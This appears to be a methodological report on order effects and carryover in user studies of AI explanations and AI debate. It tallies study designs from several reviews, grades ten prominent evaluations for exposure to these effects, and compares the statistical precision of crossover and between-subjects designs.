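Three reviews give figures on study design. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* covers 97 papers from five years of nine leading conferences on AI and human-computer interaction. Müller covers 68 studies that measured how saliency maps affect people's performance. *A Systematic Review and Taxonomy of Explanations in Decision Support* (Nunes and Jannach, 2020) covers older work on advice-giving systems, such as medical expert systems and product recommenders. Nunes and Jannach ran their literature search in August 2016.

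| Review | Between-subjects | Within-subjects | Mixed | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (97 papers) | Just over 55% | About 30% | About 15% | None listed |
| Müller (68 studies) | 22.1% | 22.1% | 47.6% | 5.9% unspecified, 2.9% with no comparison |
| Nunes and Jannach (47 studies) | 22 studies (47%) | 21 studies (45%) | Not a category | 4 studies with a single condition (9%) |

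Müller's percentages add up to slightly more than 100. The other figures imply that 32 of the 68 studies were mixed, which would be 47.1%.

All the within-subjects studies are exposed to carryover. The mixed studies are harder to classify because the label does not show which factor varied within people. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* describes a mixed study in which some participants saw several types of explanation and others saw none. Carryover could distort the comparison between types, but not the comparison between having explanations and having none. In another mixed study, *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, each participant received one type of AI help and judged ten statements, so only the statements varied within people.

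This ambiguity matters most for saliency maps, where mixed designs are the largest group. The explanation method varied in 79.4% of the studies in Müller's survey, but some also varied the type of image (14.7%) or whether the AI was right (13.2%). A study that gave each group one kind of saliency map but showed everyone both right and wrong classifications would count as mixed, even though participants could not carry anything over from one kind of map to another.

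Between 30% and 45% of the papers in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* are exposed to order and carryover effects, depending on how many of the mixed studies varied the explanations within people. For saliency maps the range is much wider, from 22% to 75%, if the upper limit also includes the four studies with an unspecified design. Nunes and Jannach's 45% falls within both ranges, but their review has no mixed category, so some mixed studies may be among the 21.

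Order can also bias studies labelled between-subjects. The second most common measure in Nunes and Jannach's review is the change in a participant's score from before to after an explanation appears. It is reasonable to compare this change between two groups given different explanations, but attributing the whole change in one group to its explanation repeats the mistake of the fixed-order studies.

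The reviews also show why researchers choose within-subjects designs, which need fewer participants. The within-subjects studies that Nunes and Jannach reviewed had a median of 40 participants, and the between-subjects studies had a median of 98. Studies with experts are often much smaller. One study in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* had five radiologists, who cannot be split evenly between two sequences.

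It is often unclear whether a study needed the smaller sample that a within-subjects design allows. Peters and Carman found that 88.2% of their 220 papers gave no reason for the sample size, such as a statistical calculation, a rule of thumb or a limited budget. That figure covers all designs, but a researcher who has not worked out how many people a between-subjects study would need cannot know that it would have been too expensive.

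### What the reviews record about order

None of this shows how many of the exposed studies balanced the order of conditions. Müller recorded 70 variables for each study, including the model's architecture and the percentage of trials on which the AI was wrong, but not the order in which participants met the conditions. Peters and Carman coded sample sizes, participants' backgrounds and how broadly the papers generalized. Mangold, Zietz and colleagues (2025), in *On the Design and Evaluation of Human-centered Explainable AI Systems*, coded 65 user studies for the properties of the system and the measures used, such as trust and ease of use. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* and Nunes and Jannach's review describe study design but give no figures for counterbalancing, period terms or carryover checks.

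According to *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, researchers with within-subjects data most often use the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences between each person's scores in two conditions. The test has no term for period and cannot estimate carryover, so many explanation studies probably leave both out of the analysis, even if the researchers balanced the order of conditions when they collected the data.

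In Müller's survey of saliency map studies, only 52.9% reported any statistical analysis of people's performance, even counting papers that merely mentioned whether a difference was significant. The other 47% cannot have reported a model with a period or carryover term.

Two counts from neighboring fields give some idea of how often researchers balance the order. *A Review of LLM-Assisted Ideation* (2025) covers studies of people who use language models to come up with ideas, for example for stories or product designs. Of the 43 papers with a user study, 15 used a within-subjects design. The review's table of designs lists a counterbalancing method for eight of these:

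| Method | Within-subjects studies |
|---|---|
| Every possible order equally often | 5 |
| Random order for each participant | 2 |
| Latin square | 1 |
| None listed | 7 |

A blank in the table may mean that the researchers balanced the order but did not report it. With only fifteen studies, the 95% confidence interval for the share without a listed method is also wide, from about 21% to 73%.

*PLanet* (2025), which introduces a programming language for describing experimental designs, reports a much larger but cruder count. It counts papers from two human-computer interaction conferences, CHI and UIST, that match certain keywords.

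| Keyword | CHI (755 papers) | UIST (101 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Within-subjects | 471 | 78 |
| Between-subjects | 254 | 9 |
| Counterbalance | 294 | 64 |
| Latin square | 107 | 20 |

One paper can match several keywords, so the overlap between keywords is unknown. Even if every "counterbalance" paper at CHI had a within-subjects design, 177 of the 471 within-subjects papers (38%) would not match "counterbalance". The same calculation for UIST gives a minimum of 14 of 78 (18%).

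The keywords probably undercount the studies that took precautions against order effects, because they only identify papers that name the precaution. *PLanet* does not have "counterbalanced" among its keywords, but it describes a within-subjects experiment in which 201 people encountered Japanese pronouns in random order. Some of the other papers may have used a Latin square without mentioning the more general term.

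### An audit of software engineering experiments

Software engineering researchers have examined how crossover studies are designed and analyzed. Their experiments resemble tests of oversight tools in some ways. Participants typically work on a programming task with one tool or technique and then on another task with a different one, and they may learn something from the first task that they use in the second.

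*Crossover Designs in Software Engineering Experiments: Benefits and Perils* (Vegas, Apa and Juristo, 2016) reports that 33 of 82 papers used crossover designs. In 17 of the 33, the analysis did not account for differences between participants, so two scores from one person were treated as if they came from two people. The three researchers published guidelines for analyzing such experiments, and Vegas later helped check whether others had followed them.

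The second audit, *Crossover Designs in Software Engineering Experiments* (Frattini, Fucci and Vegas, 2024), covered the 136 items that Google Scholar listed in March 2024 as citing the guidelines. Of these, 48 were papers with eligible crossover experiments on people, and they contained 67 experiments. The median experiment had 21 participants, and most participants were students.

The researchers looked for four threats in each of 67 experiments: practice or fatigue, an advantage of one sequence over another, differences between participants, and carryover. They then recorded what the analysis did about each threat, making 268 judgments in total.

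| Code | What the experimenters did about the threat | Share of the 268 |
|---|---|---|
| Modeled | Included it as a factor in the main analysis | 23.8% |
| Isolated | Tested it separately from the effect of the tool | 4.5% |
| Acknowledged | Only mentioned it as a limitation | 14.9% |
| Neglected | Claimed that the design made it negligible | 9.7% |
| Ignored | Neither addressed nor mentioned it | 47.0% |

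The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, 29.5%, for threats that experimenters addressed properly. The results section does not explain the difference. Even together, the modeled and isolated threats make up only 28.3%.

Of the four threats, carryover was handled worst. It was modeled in two of the 67 experiments (3%), tested for separately in another six, and only acknowledged in 17. For the remaining 42, the papers either did not mention carryover or claimed that the design took care of it. Only three experiments had a washout period, which lasted 30 minutes in one and a day in another. The third paper did not give the length. None of the experiments modeled all four threats.

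These figures are still an improvement. According to Frattini and colleagues, none of the 38 studies in the earlier sample dealt with carryover in the analysis, and only one explicitly defined its periods. (The earlier review had 33 papers, so some presumably reported more than one study.) Half of the 48 later papers had a table or figure showing the periods and sequences.

Frattini and colleagues argue that their sample gives an upper bound for the field, because everyone in it had cited the guidelines and so presumably knew about them, and experimenters who had never heard of them would probably do worse. The argument is plausible but untested. Some researchers may have learned the same methods from medical statistics and cited a textbook instead, or may have cited the guidelines only to justify using a crossover. Frattini and colleagues plan to compare their sample with papers that do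 not cite the guidelines.

### Which of these omissions matter

The audit weights all threats equally, but the consequences of leaving one out of the analysis can differ greatly from threat to threat. In the earlier crossover example, with 20 people in each sequence, a correct analysis of the 80 scores has a standard error of 2.2 points. Treating the scores as coming from 80 different people would leave the estimated effect unchanged but raise the reported standard error to 3.2 points, so the researcher could easily dismiss a real effect of five points as chance.

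Leaving the period out of the analysis usually does less harm. If practice adds 4 points and the groups are equal in size, a paired comparison without a period term has a standard error of 2.3 instead of 2.2. The loss is serious only when people change a lot during the session, as with 20 points of practice, which would raise the standard error to 3.9. This is a bigger concern in studies that measure speed than in those that measure accuracy.

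The "neglected" code therefore covers both reasonable claims that counterbalancing deals with practice and doubtful claims that it deals with carryover. Carryover is also the threat that a better analysis can do least to fix. The guidelines recommend a mixed model, a regression that includes the person, period and sequence along with the tool. In an AB/BA study with unequal carryover, this model would still give the usual biased estimate, although Frattini and colleagues write that it isolates the true effect of the tool.

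The sequence term cannot separate carryover from an advantage of one sequence over another, because it compares the total scores of the two groups, just as the old carryover test does. The audit counts an experiment that includes the term as dealing with a sequence advantage, which 38.8% of the experiments did properly. But the term could equally well reflect carryover, which only 3% modeled. In a two-condition study, the gap between those percentages depends partly on what the experimenters called the term.

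The 3% figure therefore overstates how many experimenters made an avoidable mistake in the analysis. Under the guidelines, acknowledging carryover is enough when the design cannot separate it from other effects. Bünder and Kuchen, whose experiment came closest to following the guidelines, modeled the other three threats and acknowledged carryover. To judge whether an AB/BA result is biased, it is more useful to know that 64 of the 67 experiments had no washout and that many never mentioned the problem.

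Readers who suspect carryover could at least calculate the first-period estimate from the original data, but they often cannot get the data. Of the 48 papers, 20 never made their data available, and the links to another four data sets no longer work.

### An estimate for explanation studies

Combining these counts gives a rough picture of 100 explanation studies like those in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*:

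| | Studies out of 100 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Test each person in several conditions | 30 to 45 | Counted in explanation studies |
| Do so and report no counterbalancing | 14 to 21 | Inferred from 15 studies of AI-assisted ideation |
| Do so and model carryover | About 1 | Inferred from 67 software engineering experiments |

Only the first row comes from explanation studies, and its range reflects uncertainty about mixed designs. The second row applies the ideation review's 7 in 15 to that range. Because there were few ideation studies, the plausible range is wider, from 6 to 33. The third row applies the software audit's 3%. Given sampling error, the true rate in that field could be as high as 10%, which would mean three to five explanation studies instead of one.

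A bigger uncertainty is whether explanation studies resemble those other fields. The comparison is fairly close for counterbalancing, because the ideation studies also test AI tools on people and both kinds of work appear at conferences such as CHI, where balancing the order is a familiar practice. Haygood and colleagues found a similar proportion in radiology, where 30 of the 68 experiments they surveyed balanced or randomized the order in some way.

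However, explanation studies also appear at machine learning conferences, where authors may have less experience with human experiments. In about half of the publications Müller reviewed, the user study was an add-on to a technical paper. Such studies may balance the order less often than the ideation studies do, which would make the estimate of 14 to 21 too low.

The comparison with software engineering is weaker for carryover. Many of the software engineering experiments compare ways of working, such as writing the tests before the program, which people may take hours to learn and cannot simply forget. The researchers who ran them had an obvious reason to think about carryover and had cited a paper about it. Researchers who show crowdworkers two kinds of saliency map for ten minutes each may not expect any. But explanation studies more often compare several conditions, and with a suitable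 design researchers could estimate carryover, which they could not do in an AB/BA study.

Even so, the third row is probably about right. The most common test for within-subjects data among explanation researchers is the Wilcoxon test, which cannot include carryover, so a rate of 20% or 30% would be surprising.

The table estimates how often studies take precautions. It does not show how many results are wrong. The reviews also cover only explanations, so they provide no basis for extending the figures to critiques or debates.

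Researchers could replace much of this guesswork with a direct count. Müller has published the full table of 70 variables, which lists the factors that each of the 68 studies varied within participants. They could use it to find the studies, at most about 50, that showed participants more than one kind of explanation, and then check only those papers for the order of conditions, the gap between them and the terms in the analysis.

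## Prominent evaluations examined one by one

The risk to a finding from order effects and carryover depends on which comparison supports it, what participants could have learned beforehand and how large the reported effect is. A count of how many studies balance the order of conditions leaves out these details, which usually show the direction of any error and often whether it could reverse the conclusion.

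### A checklist and three grades

Nine questions cover the main risks:

- What did the researchers assign at random?
- In what order did participants meet the conditions?
- In what order did they meet the items, including the AI's errors?
- Did they find out between trials whether they had been right?
- Did they see any item twice?
- How long was the gap between conditions?
- Does the analysis include the period or the sequence?
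- Do the researchers report first-period results?
- Are the data public?

We use the answers to give each comparison one of three grades. A comparison is *exposed* if one condition came systematically earlier than the other and the analysis cannot separate the effect of the conditions from the effect of time. It is *conditionally exposed* if the order varied but nobody has shown that carryover was harmless, so the result is right only if both conditions carried over about equally. It is *little exposed* if each person met only one of the conditions, or if the first-period results agree with the full results.

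Each grade applies to a comparison rather than a whole study, because one study can contain several. The grades cover only order effects and carryover, so a comparison with little exposure to either may still be too small to trust.

### Ten studies

Eight of the ten studies test explanations. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, measured how well students could predict a model's outputs before and after seeing explanations. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, measured the same skill, simulatability, with image classifiers. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, asked people to price apartments with a model whose workings were visible or hidden. In *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)* (2020), people labeled examples a model had selected to learn from.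 Kölmel, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*, compared three ways of exploring counterfactual explanations, which show what changes to an input would change the output. The other three are *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, the architecture study by Spitzer and colleagues, and the study of charts and images by Truss and colleagues.

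The remaining two evaluations, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) and *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), test debate. In both, a judge had to choose between two answers to a question about a story without reading the story. In the debate condition, two experts who had the story argued for opposite answers. In the alternative condition, called consultancy, a single expert argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time.

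These ten studies are well known or recent and vary in design. They illustrate how problems arise, but they are not a random sample, so surveys such as *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* are a better guide to how common each design is. None of the studies evaluates AI-written critiques of code.

| Study | Conditions compared | How participants met them | Items | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
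| Hase and Bansal | No explanations, explanations | Always in that order | Same questions twice | Exposed |
| Michael and colleagues | Debate, consultancy | Consultancy started four months later | One question per story for each judge | Exposed |
| *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* | Two kinds of explanation | Both, order balanced | AI errors at fixed positions | Conditionally exposed |
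| *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)* | Early model, late model | Both, order balanced | Selected by the model | Conditionally exposed |
| Truss and colleagues | No explanations, explanations | Both, in either order | Same charts and images twice | Conditionally exposed |
| Khan and colleagues | Debate, consultancy | Order not in the main methods section | One question per story | Conditionally exposed |
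| Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues | Visible model, hidden model | One each | Unusual apartments last | Little exposed |
| *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* | AI's answer, answer with explanations | One each | AI errors at fixed positions | Little exposed |
| Colin and colleagues | Six kinds of heatmap, none | One each | New images in each test | Little exposed |
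| Kölmel and colleagues | Three interfaces | One each | Equivalent information | Little exposed |
| Spitzer and colleagues | Three kinds of AI support, none | One each | Unaided tests before and after | Little exposed |

Among the comparisons graded "conditionally exposed", only the one by Truss and colleagues is known to have reported first-block results. It is not graded "little exposed" because its estimates of the gain in trust are too uncertain to show whether the first-block and overall results agree. The grade for Spitzer and colleagues applies to their comparison between groups, not to the fall in accuracy when the AI was no longer available.

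### Predicting a model's output before and after explanations

Hase and Bansal tested five explanation methods with 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One model classified movie reviews as positive or negative, and another predicted from a table of personal details whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Each student worked with one model and one explanation method, and ten students came back for a second test with a different combination.

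In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and predicted its outputs for new cases. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the outputs for the same new cases again. In the counterfactual test, students saw an input and the model's output, and predicted whether an edited version of the input would get the same output. For example, one edit changed "sucks" to "bothers" in the review "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two." The students answered once without explanations and once with explanations of the original output.

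The researchers chose equal numbers of cases that the model got right and wrong, so nobody could score well by guessing the true label. In the forward test, they also kept the explained examples separate from the test cases, because an explanation can give away the output it explains. But everyone answered without explanations first, so by the second attempt they had also had more practice, another look at the same questions and, in the forward test, another look at the examples. The paper is therefore wrong to state that any improvement is "attributable only to the addition of explanations".

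The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from the first attempt to the second. The first two columns divide the answers by type of data, and the last two divide the same answers by type of test.

| Method | Reviews | Income table | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME (weights for the features that mattered) | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor (a rule that nearly always gives the same output) | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
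| Prototype (a similar known case) | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision boundary (edits that flip the output) | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite (all four combined) | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only two of these twenty changes are statistically significant: LIME on the income table (p = 0.014) and Prototype in the counterfactual test (p = 0.032). Chance alone would produce about one significant result in twenty. Both results are also sensitive to small practice effects. Their 95% confidence intervals extend about 8.8 and 8.6 points either way, respectively, so if practice added 2.4 points to the LIME result, or one point to the Prototype result, the corrected interval would include zero.

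In the counterfactual test, accuracy rose with all five methods, by an average of 6 points. Either practice or five helpful methods would produce this pattern. In the forward test, the average change was close to zero, so any combined benefit from practice and explanations was small, unless fatigue offset it.

Comparing the methods with one another removes any practice effect that was the same for all of them, because each student used one method in a given test. LIME's gain on the income table was 8 points larger than the average of the other four, and Prototype's gain in the counterfactual test was 4 points larger than the average of the others, each with a margin of error of about 10 points. Neither method stands out by this stricter standard. The comparison can't show whether either is better than no explanation, because no student repeated the test without one.

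Hase and Bansal checked for regression to the mean, the tendency of people who score unusually low at first to do better the next time. Their best results came from groups that had started near or above the average, so regression is an unlikely explanation. However, a student who starts at the average can still benefit from practice.

Practice would make explanations look better than they are, so the two positive findings could be false. It would not undermine the paper's broader conclusion that most of the methods showed no clear benefit, because the true benefits would, if anything, be smaller than measured. Only substantial fatigue could have hidden a real benefit.

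### How much people learn without explanations

Colin and colleagues criticized this fixed order because it creates learning effects, and they gave each participant only one condition. Participants studied five images with the classifier's outputs, predicted its outputs for seven new images, and repeated this twice with fresh images. While studying, some also saw heatmaps of the regions that mattered, but nobody saw heatmaps during the tests.

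The groups without heatmaps give a rough idea of how much people can learn about a model from its outputs alone:

| Images | First test | Second test | Third test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | 55.7% | 66.2% | 62.9% |
| Leaves from two plant families | 70.1% | 76.8% | 78.6% |
| Two species of fox | 58.8% | 62.2% | 58.8% |

Accuracy rose by an average of 7 points between the first and second tests. If a before-and-after study had introduced heatmaps at that point, those 7 points would have looked like an effect of the heatmaps. The images in the second test may also have been easier, which would have caused the same error. The practice effect was probably smaller in Hase and Bansal's experiment, because their students got no new examples between attempts. But an effect much smaller than 7 points would have been enough to change their two positive findings.

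Colin and colleagues used separate groups and still found large benefits. The husky classifier had learned to rely on the background, such as snow or grass, and heatmaps from a method called Grad-CAM made this visible. People who studied with those heatmaps averaged 82% over the three tests, compared with 62% for people who had none. Another group saw heatmaps unrelated to the model and averaged only 59%, so participants did not improve just because a heatmap made them look harder. None of the six methods helped on the fox images.

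Exclusions could still have biased the results. Participants completed a practice exercise and a quiz before the researchers divided them into groups, so excluding those who failed could not unbalance the groups. But the researchers also excluded people who missed an easy check question during the tests, and confusing heatmaps could have made people more likely to miss it. These exclusions could hardly explain a gap of 20 points. Colin and colleagues have released their data and software, and each new method needs only its own group of about 30 people per set of images, so later researchers can add methods without repeating the whole study.

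Other researchers have changed the test. Some students in the forward test found it hard to remember what they had learned from the examples, so the experiment in *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) alternates between training and testing. Colin and colleagues kept the latest examples on the screen. According to *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), recent work replaces the human participants with language models. A language model that starts every test afresh isn't affected by practice or fatigue. But the paper's subtitle says that such simulators can bypass the explanations, and if they do, their scores would not show whether explanations help people.

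### Pricing apartments before seeing the model

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran four experiments with about 3,800 people, none of whom could take part twice. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. Some saw how the model worked, for example that it added $350,000 for each bathroom, and others saw only its predictions. Each person saw only one version, so there is little risk that order effects or carryover distorted the comparison.

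The first experiment began with ten training apartments, and participants learned the true price after each. They then priced ten ordinary apartments and two unusual ones. The last apartment had three bathrooms but one bedroom, and the model overpriced it as a result. People who could see the model's workings followed this prediction more closely than people who could not (p = 0.003). A second experiment, with prices scaled down to ordinary American levels, gave the same result.

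The third experiment measured how far people moved toward the model's predictions, so everyone priced all twelve apartments unaided before learning about the model. On the unusual apartments, people who could see the model's workings no longer did worse than the others (p = 0.337 and 0.847). The researchers suggest that people who had already priced an apartment themselves were more likely to have noticed its odd layout.

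An evaluator who had used only this unaided-first order would therefore have missed the harm. Starting unaided seems to have changed how people used the tool afterwards. The evidence is not conclusive, because the third experiment also differed in other ways: the training phase was shorter, people were reminded of their first estimates, and they no longer guessed the model's prediction. The fourth experiment also left out the guessing step but had no unaided round, and the harm reappeared, so leaving out that step does not by itself explain the third experiment's result. To settle the question, researchers would have to randomly assign people to price the apartments unaided first or to start with the model.

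A pilot for the third experiment gives unusually direct evidence of carryover. Participants priced an apartment on their own, saw the model's prediction, revised their estimate and went on to the next apartment. People who could see a simple two-feature model gave first estimates that were closer to the prediction they had not yet seen (p < 0.001). They had apparently learned from earlier apartments how much the model added for each bathroom and square foot, so their first estimates were no longer unaided.

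This affects any measure that starts from such answers. Suppose the model predicts $1.2 million. Someone who would have said $800,000 alone but says $1 million after seeing the prediction has moved halfway toward the model. If the same person has already learned the model's rules, they may say $1 million at once and not move at all. They would appear to ignore the model, although their final answer and the model's influence on it are the same. The researchers responded by moving all the unaided estimates to the start, the same compromise as in the study where 26 people judged their cases twice.

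The order of items also limits the main finding. In the first three experiments, the two unusual apartments always came last, because the researchers did not want the model's errors to reduce trust in its other predictions. Participants had therefore just seen a run of sensible predictions when they met a large error. Both groups had the same order, so it cannot have created the difference between them. But these experiments tested only errors that followed a good record, and visible workings might do less harm, or none, if an early error had already made people wary.

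### Two kinds of explanation in one session

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, participants judged whether the fat in a pictured meal exceeded a certain percentage. A simulated AI recommended an answer and explained it either with four similar meals or with a list of ingredients. Sixty-five people used both kinds of explanation, each for 12 meals in a session of about ten minutes, and the researchers balanced the order. When the AI was wrong, people were right 63% of the time with similar meals and 48% with ingredient lists (p = 0.01). The statistical analysis the researchers describe has no term for order, and they do not report results from the first blocks separately.

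Carryover probably did not produce this 15-point difference. By the bias formula, one kind of explanation would have to improve later answers by 30 points more than the other, and none of the experiments that tested people after taking an AI away found an effect nearly that large. Carryover is more likely to have made the two kinds of explanation look more alike than they are. Pictures made some of the AI's mistakes obvious, as when it mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce. A participant who learned from the pictures to watch for such mix-ups might then catch more of them with ingredient lists.

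The positions of the AI's errors probably did not distort the comparison either. In the version of the task where participants predicted the AI's answer, the researchers placed the errors at questions 4, 7, 11, 16, 22 and 23, so each half contained three. The second half had two consecutive errors near the end, just before people rated their trust. But each kind of explanation came second equally often, so both had this disadvantage equally often.

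The trust finding is less certain. On a five-point scale, people trusted the AI more with ingredient lists (3.68) than with similar meals (3.44). That gap is about the size of the overall effect in Truss and colleagues' data, where the first-block effect was less than half as large. First-block ratings would be too imprecise to resolve the question here, because with about 32 people in each group and a typical standard deviation of one point, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.25, as large as the gap.

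A comparison effect would usually widen a difference in ratings rather than reverse it, so it is unlikely to explain the study's most striking result. When participants predicted the AI's answers, 62% preferred explanations that showed similar meals, but when they made their own decisions, 63% preferred explanations that listed ingredients. Both groups saw both kinds of explanation, so carryover could explain the reversal only if it worked differently in the two tasks. The researchers also repeated both experiments with nearly the same setup and got the same main results. However, they recruited for the two tasks separately and paid $2 for one and $5 for the other, so the participants may have differed in ways unrelated to order.

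### Trust in an early and a late model

*Explainable Active Learning (XAL)* examined whether explanations help people who train a model by labeling examples trust a weak model less and a good one more. The researchers divided 36 participants into three groups of 12. One group saw only customers' profiles and judged their incomes, another also saw the model's predictions, and the third saw predictions with explanations. Each participant worked with an early and a late version of the model, in balanced order, with 20 customers for each version.

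With explanations, trust averaged 2.42 out of 5 for the early model and 2.99 for the late one. Explanations increased the difference in trust between the two models by 0.70 points compared with showing only profiles (standard error 0.31, p = 0.03). The researchers conclude that explanations help people match their trust to a model's quality.

To keep the two tasks independent, the researchers trained the late model in advance on correct labels rather than on the participant's own, so mistakes in the early task could not affect it. But this prevents carryover only through the model. Participants still remembered the other version, and they had been told that the two systems differed in performance and ability to learn. Someone who had just seen sensible explanations from the late model might rate the early one lower than if they had seen it alone.

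Such a comparison effect would mainly affect people who saw explanations, because the profiles-only group saw no predictions and had little to compare. It would therefore inflate the 0.70-point result. The overall and first-block estimates of Truss and colleagues differ by 0.16 points. If the comparison effect added that much here, the corrected result would be 0.54. Most of the estimated effect would remain, but with the same standard error it would no longer be statistically significant.

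Feedback may also have affected trust. After every ten customers, participants learned how often their answers had matched census data. The late model's queries covered harder cases, and accuracy in the explanation group was 63% with the early model and 55% with the late one. Participants who had the late model second would have seen their scores drop as the model improved, which might have made them more willing to trust it. The analysis includes the model version but not the order, and with only six people in each order it could not have estimated order effects well.

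The order is also partly unrealistic, because a person who trains a model always sees the early version first. A fixed order would be closer to real use, and changes over the session would then affect the groups with and without explanations alike.

### Separate groups that are too small

In the decision-making experiment of *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, people who saw explanations were right 74% of the time, compared with 68% for those who saw only the AI's answers (p = 0.02). Each person was given one condition, which prevents carryover between conditions, but the small group size limits the benefit of this design, since only 19 people saw answers without explanations.

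The reported degrees of freedom also show that the analysis treated 2,016 answers from 84 people as if each came from a different person. If people's underlying accuracy varies with a standard deviation of 10 points, as in the earlier worked example, the standard error of the difference is about 3.6 points and the six-point benefit is no longer significant. In this study, the finding about the AI's errors, which is conditionally exposed, is therefore more convincing than the finding about explanations in general, which is little exposed.

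Kölmel and colleagues divided 64 people among three interfaces for exploring counterfactual explanations. One kept the settings fixed, one varied them automatically and one let participants control them. Objective understanding did not differ significantly between the groups. With about 21 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only a very large difference between two groups, of nearly 0.9 standard deviations, so it offers little evidence against a moderate benefit from control.

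People with fixed settings said they understood the most, but they did no better on the objective measure. They never saw the other interfaces, so they may have judged their understanding by a lower standard.

### Judges who gain experience

Debate studies use the same judges many times, so it matters how researchers assign them and whether they improve. Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people who both debated and judged, including 12 undergraduates on a university debate team and six members of the research team. The judges chose the correct answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies.

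The researchers collected debates from February to August 2023 but introduced consultancy only in June, so the difference between the conditions is partly a difference between earlier and later sessions. They told judges the correct answer after every session to help them improve. One obvious lesson for judges was to let debates run longer, since they had ended the debate too early in a third of their mistakes.

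If judges improved over time, the study understates the advantage of debate. Suppose feedback raised their accuracy by two points a month in both conditions, and sessions of each kind were spread evenly over the months when that kind was available. The average consultancy would then have come two months later than the average debate and gained four extra points, so the true advantage would be 14 points instead of the measured 10.

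But the same people were practicing their arguments. By June, many may have become better at defending a wrong answer, which would make consultancies harder to judge and exaggerate the advantage of debate. The researchers attribute 52% of judges' errors in human consultancies to experts who obscured the relevant evidence, a skill that practice could improve. On the other hand, they attribute 46% of the errors in human debates to mistakes by the honest debater, which practice should reduce. Less experienced debaters in the spring could therefore have lowered the average for debate.

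The timing had influences in both directions, so it probably does not explain the whole ten-point advantage, but it makes the size of that advantage uncertain. Comparing consultancies only with debates from June onward would remove most of the problem, if there were enough of those debates. The researchers have published their data, but this check would need the date of each session. They also compared AI debaters with AI consultants and found no difference. Both of those conditions started partway through the study, so timing is less of a concern, but GPT-4 may have been too weak a debater to show an advantage.

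Memory of the stories should not have affected the results, because no one judged two questions about the same story. The effect of knowing the study's purpose is harder to rule out. Members of the research team knew which condition they hoped would win, and every judge could see whether one expert was arguing or two.

Khan and colleagues reduced the effect of early practice by training their judges first. They recruited 30 people and, after a test phase, kept 21 based on how well they agreed with one another and explained their decisions. They did not select for correct answers, since real overseers might not know the answers. The judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with only the question and the two possible answers.

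The main methods section does not say how the researchers divided the judges between debate and consultancy, so the grade in the table assumes that the same judges did both. A judge who had watched debaters expose each other's misleading quotations might then question a lone consultant more sharply. This would raise accuracy in later consultancies and make debate look less useful than it is. If debate had no real advantage, carryover could produce the ten-point gap only if consultancy improved later judging by 20 points more than debate did, which is very unlikely. If each judge did only one of the two, this risk would not arise.

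*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* compares judges' answers before and after a debate. The order in such a comparison is always fixed, so if judges can reason about the question without the debaters, some of the improvement may come from a second attempt. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, however, judges had not read the story, and their initial confidence in either answer was between 45% and 55% in 91% of debates, so more time to think would hardly have helped them.

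## Designs that avoid or measure carryover, and what they cost

Researchers can avoid most of the problems found in these evaluations, but each remedy requires more participants, longer sessions or an extra assumption. Whether a remedy is worthwhile depends on how much precision a crossover adds and how much bias carryover introduces.

### How precise the basic designs are

Suppose a study has N participants. Their scores on a block of questions have a standard deviation of s, and r is the correlation between a person's scores on two blocks. If r is near 1, people who do well on one block also do well on the other. If r is 0, one score is no help in predicting the other. The variance of the estimated effect, which is the square of its standard error, is then:

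| Design | Variance |
|---|---|
| Between-subjects, one block each | 4s²/N |
| Unaided baseline, then random assignment | 4s²(1 − r²)/N |
| AB/BA crossover | 2s²(1 − r)/N |

In the between-subjects design, each group has N/2 people, so each group's average has a variance of 2s²/N. These variances add, so the difference between the two averages has a variance of 4s²/N. Adjusting for a baseline score removes the share of this variance that people's earlier scores predict, r², which leaves 4s²(1 − r²)/N. In the crossover, each person's difference between conditions has a variance of 2s²(1 − r), so the average of N such differences has a variance of 2s²(1 − r)/N.

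With 60 participants, a standard deviation of 15 percentage points and a correlation of 0.25 between a participant's two scores, the standard error is 3.9 points for a between-subjects design, 3.8 for the same design with a baseline measurement, and 2.4 for a crossover. A between-subjects study without a baseline would need 160 participants to match the crossover's standard error.

However, the crossover tests each person for twice as long. Its 60 participants complete 120 blocks, while the 160 people in the between-subjects study complete one each. The crossover therefore saves a quarter of the testing time, and in general the fraction saved equals r. If a between-subjects study with 60 participants also gave each person two blocks, both in the same condition, the variance would be 2s²(1 + r)/N and the standard error would fall from 3.9 to 3.1. This two-block design is a fairer comparison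 with the crossover when participants are hard to recruit but willing to stay.

### When carryover cancels the advantage

A precise estimate can still be far from the truth if it is biased. Mean squared error, the average squared distance between the estimate and the true effect, counts both problems:

mean squared error = variance + bias²

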